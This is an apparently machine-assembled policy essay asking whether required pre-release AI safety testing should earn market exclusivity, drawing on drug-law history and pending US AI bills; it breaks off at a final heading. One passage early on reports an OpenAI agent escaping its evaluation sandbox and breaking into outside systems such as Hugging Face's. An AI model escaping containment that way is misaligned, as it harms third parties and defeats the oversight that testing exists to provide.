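# Should mandatory safety testing of AI before release be repaid with exclusivity?

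## Required testing and the case for repaying it

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model for dangerous abilities and failures before its developer releases it. Governments have begun to require versions of it for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Drug regulation has long had a similar rule. Since 1962 US law has required drug firms to prove that a medicine works before selling it, and since 1984 it has also restored part of the selling time lost to that proof by giving firms extra protection from competitors. Whether AI law should do the same depends on what the extra protection achieved for drugs, who paid for it, and whether such protection is worth much to the maker of a product that goes out of date in months.

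### Who pays for testing and who gains

A developer that must test before release pays for staff, computing time and outside evaluators, and loses sales while the tests run. Much of the benefit goes to other people, since an unsafe model can harm firms that did not build it. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent, using two of the company's models during an evaluation, escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the evaluation. Because testing can itself cause harm, the amount of testing a law produces is a poor measure of safety unless someone also checks how well the developer did it.

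A developer left to itself will test too little. Let *B* be the harm that a further round of tests would prevent, *C* the direct cost of the tests, and *D* the profit the developer loses by waiting. The developer would bear only a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems, so it runs the tests voluntarily only if *sB* is greater than *C* + *D*. Society wants the tests whenever *B* is greater than *C* + *W*, where *W* is everything society loses by getting the model later. As an invented example, suppose the tests would prevent $500 million of harm, of which the developer would bear a tenth, and that they cost $20 million to run and $100 million in lost profit. The developer would skip them, because it would spend or forgo $120 million to avoid a $50 million loss. Society would want them unless the delay cost it more than $480 million.

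A legal duty to test closes that gap without compensating firms, at least where the product still earns money after the delay. One argument for repayment, made by drug firms, is that some products are never developed because testing uses up too many of their protected years for them to earn enough. Another is that repayment encourages more careful testing. A regulator can make a firm run a test, but it is much harder to make the firm search thoroughly for problems, and a firm that gets its time back has less reason to rush. Few people worry that too few companies want to build frontier models, so the case for repayment in AI has to rest mostly on this second argument.

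This is the less well tested of the two arguments, and it has an obvious flaw. A developer that earns protection for every month of testing has a reason to test for longer, but not necessarily more thoroughly. Some of the reward will also go to developers that would have tested just as well without it. Economists call that part rent, meaning profit beyond what was needed to bring about the testing or the product.

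### Patents, copies and exclusivity

Exclusivity is a period in which the law keeps some or all competitors out of a market. Drug law has several kinds, and one hypothetical drug is enough to illustrate the differences.

Suppose a firm files a patent on a new compound in 2000. A US patent now lasts 20 years from filing, so this one runs to 2020. Clinical trials and government review last until 2012, which leaves the firm eight years to sell the drug without competition from copies. This period is the drug's effective market life. In 2020 other firms can bring in generics, which are copies approved partly on the basis of the original's test results. A generic maker has to show that its version contains the same active ingredient and that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent, but it does not have to repeat the trials that showed the drug to be safe and effective.

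Patent term extension is the kind of repayment most like a refund. It extends the patent past 2020 to make up for some of the years before 2012. The extended right still attaches to the invention, so rivals can challenge the patent in court or design around it.

If the trials had dragged on until 2018, the patent would have had two years left. Five years of data exclusivity, starting at approval, would have barred rivals from relying on the first firm's test results until 2023. A rival with enough money could still have run its own trials and entered once the patent lapsed, though few would have bothered for a drug that others could soon copy cheaply. Market exclusivity blocks this route too, because the regulator approves no rival version until the period ends, even if the rival has done all the testing itself. US law gives drugs for rare diseases seven years of this stronger protection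 against rival versions of the same drug for the same disease.

All of these cost somebody money. Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, consider a branded drug with $1 billion in yearly sales. If generics would take 80 percent of the market in their first year and sell at a 40 percent discount, keeping them out for that year moves $320 million ($1 billion × 80% × 40%) from purchasers to the branded firm, or tens of millions per month. These assumptions are on the cautious side, since generics typically take 95 percent of the market or more. But Hemphill and Sampat also cite estimates that bringing a new drug to market costs over $1.5 billion, including spending on the many candidates that fail. A firm that expected to spend that much and be copied immediately would have little reason to develop a drug.

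### The bargain of 1984

A duty to test need not be paired with a reward, and the requirement to test whether drugs work originally came without one. In 1962, after doctors complained that firms were heavily marketing patented drugs of limited use, Congress passed the Kefauver Act. Until then, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had focused mainly on safety. The new law required evidence that a drug works, which in practice meant clinical trials. Senator Estes Kefauver, the law's driving force, wanted to combine more testing with less protection. One of his proposals would have forced firms to license every patented drug to competitors after three years, for royalties of no more than 8 percent of sales.

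Drug patents kept running during trials. Firms filed for a patent when they discovered a compound, and patents at the time lasted 17 years from the date of issue. In an example from Hemphill and Sampat, a firm with a patent issued in 1970 and trials that ended in 1975 had 12 years left. Branded firms blamed this lost patent time for a decline in the number of new drugs.

The 1962 law also made it harder to bring generic copies of newer drugs to market. In 1969 the FDA opened a shortcut for generic versions of drugs that dated from before the law, but anyone who wanted to copy a newer drug had to file a full application, including trials, even though the drug had already been tested. Reportedly, more than 100 of these newer drugs had no generic competitor even after their patents had run out. Required testing had shortened the time drugs were sold under patent, but it also protected them from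 generic competition after their patents expired, with no set end date.

A fight followed between two industries that wanted opposite things. Lietzan (2018), in *The History and Political Economy of the Hatch–Waxman Amendments*, describes it in detail, drawing partly on conversations with participants. From the late 1970s, patent owners in several regulated industries asked Congress to restore the time they lost to testing and review. The FDA supported them on drugs, perhaps because its review programme was being blamed for short patents. The patent office supported them on grounds of equal treatment. Public Citizen, a consumer group, opposed them, arguing that patients would pay high prices for longer. Opponents also doubted that innovation had declined, that short patents were the cause, and that longer ones would reverse it. Those doubts apply equally to any promise that exclusivity will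 improve AI testing.

The patent owners' bill passed the Senate, but in September 1982 it fell five votes short in the House, where supporters had put it on a fast-track calendar that required a supermajority. The patent owners never got as good a chance again. Generic firms had by then organised against the bill, and a series of defeats in Congress, at the FDA and in court led them to seek a law of their own. They formed a new lobbying group and found a sponsor in Representative Henry Waxman. The two sides negotiated the outline of a deal in private between July 1983 and January 1984. Waxman and his staff then filled in details that the patent owners had not expected and did not like, and some patent owners outside the drug industry left the coalition. Congress passed the result in 1984 as the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act.

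Generic firms got their shortcut for newer drugs and permission to make and test copies while the original's patent was still in force. The first generic firm to challenge a listed patent could also earn 180 days without competition from other generics. Branded firms got an extension of one patent per drug, which restored part of the lost time within fixed limits. They also got five years without generic competition for any drug with a new active ingredient, whether or not it was patented. A branded firm that promptly sued a challenger could delay the FDA's approval of the copy for up to 30 months.

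Most scholars and judges describe the 1984 Act as a compromise in which each side gained and lost something. Lietzan disagrees, arguing that it left generic firms better off and patent owners worse off. The argument is persuasive given where the two sides started. Before the Act, a branded firm could remain free of generic competition after its patent expired, because a copier had to pay for a full set of trials. The Act removed that requirement. The five guaranteed years of exclusivity and partial patent extension that branded firms received may well have been worth less than the protection they lost. But Lietzan is careful to limit the claim to 1984, and branded firms have since had four decades to make more of what they were given. Hemphill and Sampat judge the law a success at getting generics onto the market, but call it as a whole "a convoluted and expensive approach to balancing innovation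 and competition".

Testing was already compulsory when Congress struck the Hatch-Waxman bargain in 1984, and this matters more than who won it. The deal did not require branded firms to run better trials, or more of them, in return for the added protection. Congress wanted cheap generic copies while keeping drug development worthwhile. Citing Hatch-Waxman as proof that exclusivity pays for thorough testing credits the law with a purpose its drafters did not have.

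### What AI developers must do before release

AI law is less settled, and debate about it tends to conflate duties that affect a developer's selling time differently. A duty to disclose requires a developer to publish or report what it did. This involves paperwork and occasional embarrassment but takes up hardly any selling time, so there is little to repay. A duty to test requires the developer to carry out evaluations, whoever reads the results, which takes time that it partly controls. A duty to obtain approval requires it to wait until an official or a licensed body agrees to the release. This adds a delay that the developer does not control, and is the closest of the three to the drug firms' old complaint.

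American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. How much a developer tests therefore depends largely on the commitments in its own framework. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. The heaviest state duties fall on what the statutes call large frontier developers, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that only this category has a revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*,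 from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and to reduce the risks it finds. The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A provider does not need a regulator's permission to release a model, but the European Commission can later order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

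No federal law in the United States requires an evaluation of risk before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a December 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Existing federal reviews rest on an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Haug Partners, *AI Regulation in Development?*, 2026), broke with an earlier hands-off policy. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes voluntary reviews for developers and a clearinghouse in which industry and government work together on cybersecurity.

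Safety testing before release may no longer be voluntary in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A developer waiting for informal approval from Washington loses the same weeks of sales as one waiting for a licence, but has no statute under which to claim that time back.

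Congress is considering several bills, none of which is law. The oldest of the three main House and Senate proposals is the FRONTIER Act, which began as part of a 269-page discussion draft in June and reached the House seven weeks later. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for federal oversight of "the development and deployment of frontier artificial intelligence". It sorts developers into tiers, each with its own duties plus those of the tiers below it. Restrepo (2026) sets out the main duties in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Large developers would publish a framework covering risk thresholds, security and decisions about deployment, and the very largest would hire licensed independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that assess how well a developer manages its risks. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative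 Lori Trahan's office, puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day and says the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities if a catastrophic risk were imminent. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

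Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), comes closest to drug law because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before deployment, including deployment within the company, so a developer could lose the use of a model for its own research as well as the sales. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues regard as the bill's biggest weakness. The bill is the only one of the three with a Republican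 sponsor. That sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Sara Jacobs's office, that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use.

In July Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill for a framework to test frontier models before deployment. In September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a duty of care for developers and a government power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies would be able to contest a block in federal court. The senators had not published any text and still disagreed about who would run the tests.

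| Law or proposal | Main duty | Who tests | Can anyone stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Disclose | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Test | The developer | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Federal arrangements of 2026 | Voluntary review | Developers with federal agencies | Not on paper |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Disclose and accept outside checks | Licensed private verifiers | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
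| MONITOR Act (pending) | Obtain approval | Private verifiers | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Test and meet federal standards | Government evaluators | Yes, the Commerce Secretary |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Duty of care | In dispute | Yes, with a right to go to court |

It is hard to say how long required testing would delay a model's release, because much depends on the examiner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint for mandatory evaluation before release and concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) allowed. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The report adds that, with only about five frontier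 developers to examine, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. If a model waits two months in an agency's queue, the developer loses two months of sales and the public gains no testing from the delay. Drug law repays time spent in review as well as time spent in trials, and legislators would have to decide whether an AI law should do the same.

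None of these laws and bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, offers developers exclusivity in return for delay. They rely on penalties, auditors, liability and powers to block releases. The closest idea in AI policy is to shield certified developers from some lawsuits, but that keeps no competitor out of the market. No published proposal appears to offer a period of exclusivity in return for testing, so an AI version of the 1984 bargain is hypothetical for now, and the evidence for or against it has to come mainly from the drug industry.

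To judge whether required testing should be repaid with exclusivity, one would compare developers that must test and earn exclusivity for it with developers that must test and earn nothing. There is a case for exclusivity only if the first group runs more evaluations, gives outsiders better access, or catches more dangerous behaviour before release. Longer testing would not count as a gain by itself. Any gain must be weighed against higher prices for customers, the products that rivals cannot sell, and the extra profit for developers who would have done the work anyway. Much depends on the compensation rate, which is the number of months of protection a developer earns for each extra month of testing. If the rate is too low, developers won't change what they do, and if it is too high, they will use testing as a pretext for protection.

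## How lost selling time changes what firms develop and test

A law that grants one month of protection for every month of testing does not fully repay the firm, because the firm loses a month of sales at launch and gets a month back only when its protection would otherwise have ended, often more than a decade later. A simple model gives the share of the loss that the firm recovers.

### What a repaid month is worth

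Suppose a firm patents a product and starts testing it immediately. It tests for *t* years, then launches and earns the same profit every month until its protection ends, when copies take all of its sales. Without repayment, protection would end *T* years after testing starts. The law extends protection by *ct* years, where *c* is the compensation rate, so the firm sells under protection for *G* = *T* + *ct* − *t* years. The firm discounts the future at a rate *r*, so it values a dollar due in *x* years at e^(−*rx*) dollars now.

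If the firm tests for one more month, it loses a month's profit at date *t*. Its protection then ends *c* months later, which brings in *c* months' profit at date *T* + *ct*. Those dates lie *G* years apart, so at the time of the loss each dollar of the gain is worth e^(−*rG*). Dividing the gain by the loss gives:

share of the lost month repaid = *c* · e^(−*rG*)

With a discount rate of 10 percent and 12 protected years, a month of sales added at the end is worth e^(−1.2), or about 30 percent, of a month lost at the start. The firm therefore recovers 30 percent of its loss at a compensation rate of one month of protection per month of testing, and 15 percent at a rate of one half. If the product earns $50 million a month, the firm loses $50 million for each month of testing and gets protection worth $15 million or $7.5 million. It would need about 3.3 months of protection per month of testing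 to break even. Above that rate, it could profit by prolonging tests unnecessarily.

The table shows the share repaid at a compensation rate of one. For a rate of one half, halve the figures.

| Protected life after launch (*G*) | *r* = 5% | *r* = 10% | *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 8 years | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| 12 years | 55% | 30% | 9% |

A single value of *G* is a simplification, but not an extreme one for drugs. Durvasula and Ouellette find in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race* that the average drug's time without generic competition has hardly changed in four decades. The right discount rate is more debatable. Kong and Zhao (2025) use 8.6 percent for drug firms in *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, which would make the repaid share 36 percent at a compensation rate of one.

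Late repayment is also poor value for whoever funds it. If a government health programme discounts the future at 5 percent a year, an extra month of high prices in 12 years' time would cost it 55 percent of a month's profit in today's terms, but would be worth only 30 percent to the firm. The gap widens if the firm discounts the future more heavily.

Sales rarely stay flat. If profit depends on the calendar date, as it might for a drug against a spreading disease, the formula must also include the profit in the added month divided by the profit in the lost month as a factor. Growth of 5 percent a year raises the repaid share from 30 to 55 percent, and a decline of 5 percent a year cuts it to 17 percent. A 5 percent yearly risk that something better replaces the product has the same effect as the decline, which matters for products that become outdated as quickly as AI models do.

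More often, a drug's sales build up from its launch, whenever that happens. A month's delay then pushes the whole sales curve back and cuts off its last month. The shares move in the same directions but by less, to 38 percent with growth and 23 percent with decline. Kong and Zhao estimated such curves from US sales data and found large differences between types of medicine in how fast sales rise and how soon they fall. A drug for a passing outbreak earns most of its revenue well before its protection ends, so extending the protection adds little. For cancer drugs, they predict that one more year of exclusivity would raise lifetime revenue by close to 5 percent.

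### Why a fixed prize does not lengthen testing

Lawmakers could instead offer a fixed prize, such as two extra years of protection for any product that passes its tests. The prize would make more products worth developing, because firms would earn more from success. But it would not reward a firm for testing longer. Once a firm expects to pass, another month of testing delays the two extra years without adding to them.

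Testing doesn't shorten a fixed period of protection that starts at launch. Each extra month of testing makes the period end a month later, as a compensation rate of one would. The five years of data exclusivity that US law gives a new active ingredient work this way when the patent has little time left. But in the 12-year example, the firm still bears 70 percent of the cost of an extra month of testing, and it gets no more protected time than if it had finished sooner.

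In either case, the firm will test for longer than the law requires only if it gets something else out of the testing, such as better odds of approval, stronger sales or fewer lawsuits. Exclusivity can therefore change which products a firm develops without changing how thoroughly it tests them. Most of the evidence from medicine is about the choice of products.

### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

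Two trials of prostate cancer treatments, both published in 2011, show how much the required testing time can vary. In the trial of a treatment for cancer that had already spread, researchers followed patients for a median of 12.8 months, and the trial took three years. The other trial tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate. Those patients live much longer, so researchers had to follow them for a median of 9.1 years to see a difference in survival, and the trial took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for the long one.

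A firm that filed a 20-year patent at the start of each trial would have 17 years of protected sales for the first treatment and two for the second. At a discount rate of 10 percent and equal yearly profits, the first would be worth about 20 times as much to the firm as the second. Part of that difference is reasonable, because patients also benefit from getting a treatment sooner. But if protection never ended, the first would be worth only about 4.5 times as much, so the rest of the difference arises because the patent term runs during the trials.

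Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, used these two trials to introduce a much larger study of whether firms avoid drugs that take a long time to test. Nobody can count the trials that firms decided not to run, so they studied cancer, where doctors classify patients by the organ affected and how far the disease has spread. These categories show which groups a drug could serve, whether or not anyone has developed one. The FDA usually wants evidence that a cancer drug extends life, so each group's survival time also indicates how long a trial would have to last.

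Budish and colleagues matched trials registered between 1973 and 2011 to survival records for 201 combinations of cancer and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, who had a five-year survival rate of around 10 percent. Patients with localised cancer had a survival rate of about 70 percent and just over 6,000 trials. Fewer than 600 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with more than 17,000 for cancers that had returned after treatment. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost to each cancer made little difference.

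This pattern doesn't prove that slow testing drives firms away. There might be fewer promising ideas for drugs to treat early cancers, or patients might be less willing to pay for those drugs. To check, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which firms can finish trials sooner by using a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as cholesterol level that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In leukaemias and lymphomas, blood cell counts and related bone marrow measures track survival well, and the FDA has long accepted them as surrogate endpoints. Among the drug approvals that Budish and colleagues could trace, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, against 53 percent for other cancers.

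Longer survival did not discourage research on blood cancers, where trials can use surrogates. This is what we would expect if slow trials were the problem. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about 112 percent more trials than other cancers. The difference appeared where survival was long and a surrogate would save years. Where patients died quickly and a surrogate would save little time, the numbers of trials were similar. This counts against the simplest objection, that blood cancers are just easier to study, since that should have led to more trials at every survival rate.

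Even so, a government that cared only about patients would also favour projects that finish sooner, so a response to delay is not necessarily a mistake. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 percent fewer privately funded ones, a difference of 4.4 points. Essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded.

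The comparison is informative but imperfect, because sponsorship records were missing for about half of the trials and public agencies may deliberately fund what firms neglect. If agencies do this, the gap would still point to underinvestment by firms but would be a poor guide to its size.

Drugs that prevent cancer fit the same account. US regulators had approved six when Budish and colleagues wrote their paper. Four reached the market on surrogate endpoints, including the cervical cancer vaccines, whose trials measured infection with the virus that causes the disease. The other two relied mainly on publicly funded trials. No firm had brought a cancer prevention drug to market by paying for a trial long enough to measure cancer cases.

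Budish and colleagues then estimated how many years of life patients had lost because of the long trials. They compared how much five-year survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for blood cancers and for other cancers, and calculated how many more people would have survived if survival had improved as much for the other cancers. The average shortfall was 13.2 percentage points, or about 1.07 years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, this was about 890,000 life-years. At $100,000 per life-year, the loss was $89 billion, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

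There are two reasons for caution about the 890,000 life-years. The interval is wide, and the figure estimates what shorter trials might have gained, rather than the harm done by patents. Shorter trials would help patients even if firms' incentives were perfect, so an exclusivity law that left trials just as long could recover only an unknown part of the loss.

### Short patents or impatient firms

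Firms may avoid slow projects because testing uses up patent time, or because managers and investors put too little weight on distant profits, which economists call corporate short-termism. Either would lead to fewer trials for patients who live longer and make firms more sensitive to delay than public agencies. Budish and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which matters more.

Whether exclusivity would help depends on which cause matters more. If firms drop slow projects mainly because testing uses up patent time, a later end date should bring those projects back. If the main cause is impatience, a later end date could do almost nothing, because the extra money comes when firms value it least. In the table above, raising the discount rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts the repaid share over 12 years from 30 percent to 9 percent.

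Budish and colleagues nevertheless conclude that patent law has the incentives backwards. Because patents run for a fixed term from filing, the products that take longest to test get the fewest protected years after launch, whereas in their model the best policy gives them the most. They reason that firms pursue slow projects only when the product is unusually valuable, so the additional projects that longer protection would encourage are especially worth having, and the higher prices that come with it are far in the future. They call the patent extension in the 1984 Act, which restores part of the time spent in trials up to statutory caps, "directionally correct" but too small. Their result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that firms capture the same share of a product's value however long it is delayed, and it does not account for how firms might manipulate a more generous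 rule.

The other remedies they consider work whichever cause is responsible. A public subsidy pays the firm at the start, when an impatient firm values money most. A good surrogate endpoint shortens the test, so the firm loses less time and patients get the drug sooner. Using the comparison with blood cancers, Budish and colleagues estimate that bringing a drug to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

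Such measures have helped firms develop drugs to prevent heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that followed people for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors. Later trials helped validate them, and firms could then test drugs by measuring blood pressure or cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks. Almost all the main preventive heart drugs, including statins, reached the market this way. No firm had much reason to pay for the Framingham work itself, because every competitor could use the results.

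But a surrogate can mislead. The level of a protein called PSA tends to rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but the protein does not drive the disease, so a drug could lower PSA levels without helping anyone live longer. If regulators accept a poor surrogate, more drugs reach the market based on tests that reveal less. Finding a quick test that predicts the real outcome takes research, which exclusivity for individual products does not reward.

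### Pioneers wait longer than followers

Regulators also take longer to review some products than others. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first firm to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to the US market spent 7.2 months longer in review than the firms that followed, a difference of 34 percent. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs a firm more than 7 percent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market.

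Stern found that the newness of the technology explained little of the regulatory delay. Review times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Small firms were also less likely to be pioneers, as one would expect if they are less able to bear the delay.

A pioneer in this position loses selling time while the regulator works out what to ask for, and its rivals benefit because they apply afterwards. Repaying firms for each month lost would give the pioneer more than the followers, which seems fair, but it would leave the cause of the delay in place and make customers pay higher prices. Publishing clear guidelines early would save the pioneer the same months without raising prices.

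### Five extra years for antibiotics

Cancer research shows how firms respond to delay. Antibiotics offer a more direct test of how they respond to added exclusivity. Bacteria become resistant to the drugs in use, so medicine needs a steady supply of new ones. Doctors try to keep new antibiotics effective by prescribing them as little as possible, which makes sense for public health but discourages firms that have to earn their money back from sales. In 2012 Congress responded with the Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act, which gives five more years of exclusivity to drugs that treat serious bacterial or fungal infections. For a drug with a new active ingredient, this extended the term from five years to ten.

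Kong and Zhao compared antibacterial and antifungal drugs, which could qualify, with antiviral drugs and vaccines, which could not. They counted patents, laboratory studies, clinical trials and US launches in each group from 2005 to 2019, and asked whether the gap between the groups changed after 2010, when the bill first appeared in Congress. The sample contained 1,473 drug candidates in the eligible group and 3,485 in the comparison group.

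The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the Act. Viral and bacterial infections often occur together, so changes in demand should affect both groups. Most firms work on only one of the two because the science differs, so it is less likely that they moved money from antivirals to antibiotics. Trends in patents and in preclinical studies, the laboratory and animal work that comes before human trials, were also similar in the two groups before the bill. But the Act also gave qualifying drugs faster review and closer contact with the FDA, and the comparison cannot separate these benefits from the extra five years of exclusivity.

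Patent filings for the eligible group rose by about 47 percent relative to the comparison group. This is the firmest of the results, but by itself it is weak evidence of new medicines, because firms may have patented more of the ideas they already had. Zhao and Kong (2026), in slides also titled *Policy Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation*, break the increase down by type. Patents on drug products rose by roughly 12 percent, and patents on new uses, formulations, combinations and processes rose by 26 percent. Patents on diagnostics rose by 48 percent, even though the Act gives diagnostics no exclusivity. Better prospects for antibiotics might make tests for infections more valuable, but such a large rise could also mean that something besides the Act was drawing firms to the field.

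The evidence that research increased is weaker. Preclinical studies rose by about 33 percent in 2019, the last year of the data, but the average increase over the whole period was not statistically significant. Kong and Zhao found no increase in phase 1 trials, which test a drug in people for the first time, or in phase 2 trials. Phase 3 trials, the large studies that usually decide approval, rose by about 85 percent, but the numbers were small and the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. A second method, which tracked each drug from year to year, gave a clearer result. The yearly chance that a drug moved into phase 3 rose by 4.9 percentage points, nearly double the earlier rate.

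A later abstract of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, and supply is elastic* (2025), states some of these claims more cautiously, describing the increases in preclinical studies and phase 3 trials as "suggestive evidence".

The effect was largest for the drugs the Act should have helped most. If a drug's patent is young, five more years of exclusivity may run out before the patent does and add nothing. The extra exclusivity was worth much more for drugs with patents between 10 and 20 years old, and their yearly chance of entering phase 3 rose by 18.4 percentage points. This makes it more plausible that exclusivity, and not just faster review, influenced firms.

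It also suggests that the Act mostly revived old projects. In 2013, the start-up Zavante began developing intravenous fosfomycin for the US market. Several European countries and Japan had used an intravenous form since the 1970s, and the US had approved an oral version in 1996. Zavante's chief executive said that the drug had only three years of patent protection left and that the company could not have developed it without the Act. The project might have given American patients a useful treatment, but it did not involve discovering a new drug.

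### How many of the drugs were new

Darrow and Kesselheim (2020) called the GAIN Act's results disappointing, largely because few qualifying drugs attacked bacteria in a new way. Kong and Zhao reply that this standard is too narrow, since a new combination or a new use of an old drug can also be valuable. They add that drugs with a product patent, which they treat as a sign of novelty, were more likely than others to advance to phase 3 after the Act.

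Majewska (2022), in *Incentivizing novelty in antibiotic development*, tested the question with a different database and a stricter definition of novelty, counting a project as novel only if no drug on the market when it began worked by the same mechanism. Projects that qualified for the Act's benefits had a success rate in clinical trials 21 percentage points higher than similar projects before 2012. But the improvement came only from projects that used known mechanisms, and Majewska found no effect on novel ones.

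The two studies can be reconciled because they define novelty differently. Kong and Zhao would count a new molecule with a product patent as novel even if it belonged to a familiar class of antibiotics, but Majewska would not. Majewska's definition is more useful for resistance, because bacteria that resist one drug in a class are often close to resisting the next. By that definition, Darrow and Kesselheim were right to be disappointed, even if they understated how much activity the Act produced.

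Majewska also modeled how firms decide, at each stage, whether to continue developing an antibiotic. The extra exclusivity influenced their decisions only at the final stage. Research subsidies, which had grown over the same period, mattered far more at the early stages. In simulations, the two policies together raised the number of antibiotics reaching the market by 20 percent, with most of the gain coming from the subsidies. The delay model predicts this, because a firm that is ten years from launch, with several likely points of failure ahead, puts a low value on extra sales years after launch, while a firm about to start phase 3 is much closer to them.

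Exclusivity is also worth little on a product that hardly sells. Darrow and Powers (2025), in *Antimicrobial Resistance*, mention that Achaogen's new antibiotic for urinary tract infections had earned less than $1 million when the company went bankrupt. Doubling the drug's period of exclusivity would not have saved the company. Research on rare diseases is consistent with this. After a 1983 law granted seven years of exclusivity to drugs for rare diseases, along with tax credits, clinical trials increased most for the more common of those diseases.

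Estimates of how strongly drug development responds to money in general vary with the outcome measured. Kong and Zhao calculate that a 1 percent rise in expected revenue increased progress into phase 3 by 2.6 to 3.4 percent, and they cite earlier estimates of about 4 percent for drugs and 2.75 percent for vaccines. An estimate limited to new molecules was only 0.23 percent. The studies cover different medicines and periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that extra revenue increases development activity more than it increases the number of new drugs.

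### More drugs or better-tested drugs

None of these figures measures how well firms tested their products. An extra phase 3 trial may mean that one more drug went through the usual process. Better testing would mean enrolling more patients, following them for longer, comparing the drug with the best available treatment or looking harder for side effects. Neither Kong and Zhao nor Majewska set out to measure any of this. Their results support the argument that exclusivity can bring more products into development, but not that it makes firms more careful.

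The GAIN Act gave firms no particular reason to test drugs more carefully. *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* explains that a drug qualifies if it can treat certain serious or life-threatening infections. A firm that runs the smallest acceptable trial gets the same five years of extra exclusivity as one that runs a much better trial.

Many firms have met the requirement with non-inferiority trials, which show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* criticises the FDA for approving antibiotics under the Act on the basis of such trials, often in patients for whom other drugs already worked. Some of the studies had no stated hypothesis or did not use statistics properly. Darrow and Powers cite a review of antibiotics approved between 2010 and 2015,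 which found that none improved survival or reduced disability more than existing treatment in its main trials. Among those approved between 2016 and 2019, three trials did show superiority, but this was due to urine culture results rather than how patients fared.

There is a case for accepting such evidence, because patients whose infections resist every available drug are rare and enrolling enough of them for a trial could take years. A drug that is only as good as the old ones today could also save lives once the old ones fail. The FDA relies on a version of this argument, but the new drugs' benefit to patients whose existing treatment has failed remains largely untested. Congress could have made the five years depend on a trial in those patients or on a follow-up study after launch. It rewarded approval instead, which gave firms a strong incentive to seek approval with the least evidence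 the FDA would accept.

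## How patent term extension repays testing time

The length of a patent term extension, which brand-name drug companies won in 1984, depends on how long a drug's trials and the FDA's review took. The GAIN Act, by contrast, gave qualifying antibiotics five more years of exclusivity regardless of how long their trials took.

### Which products and patents qualify

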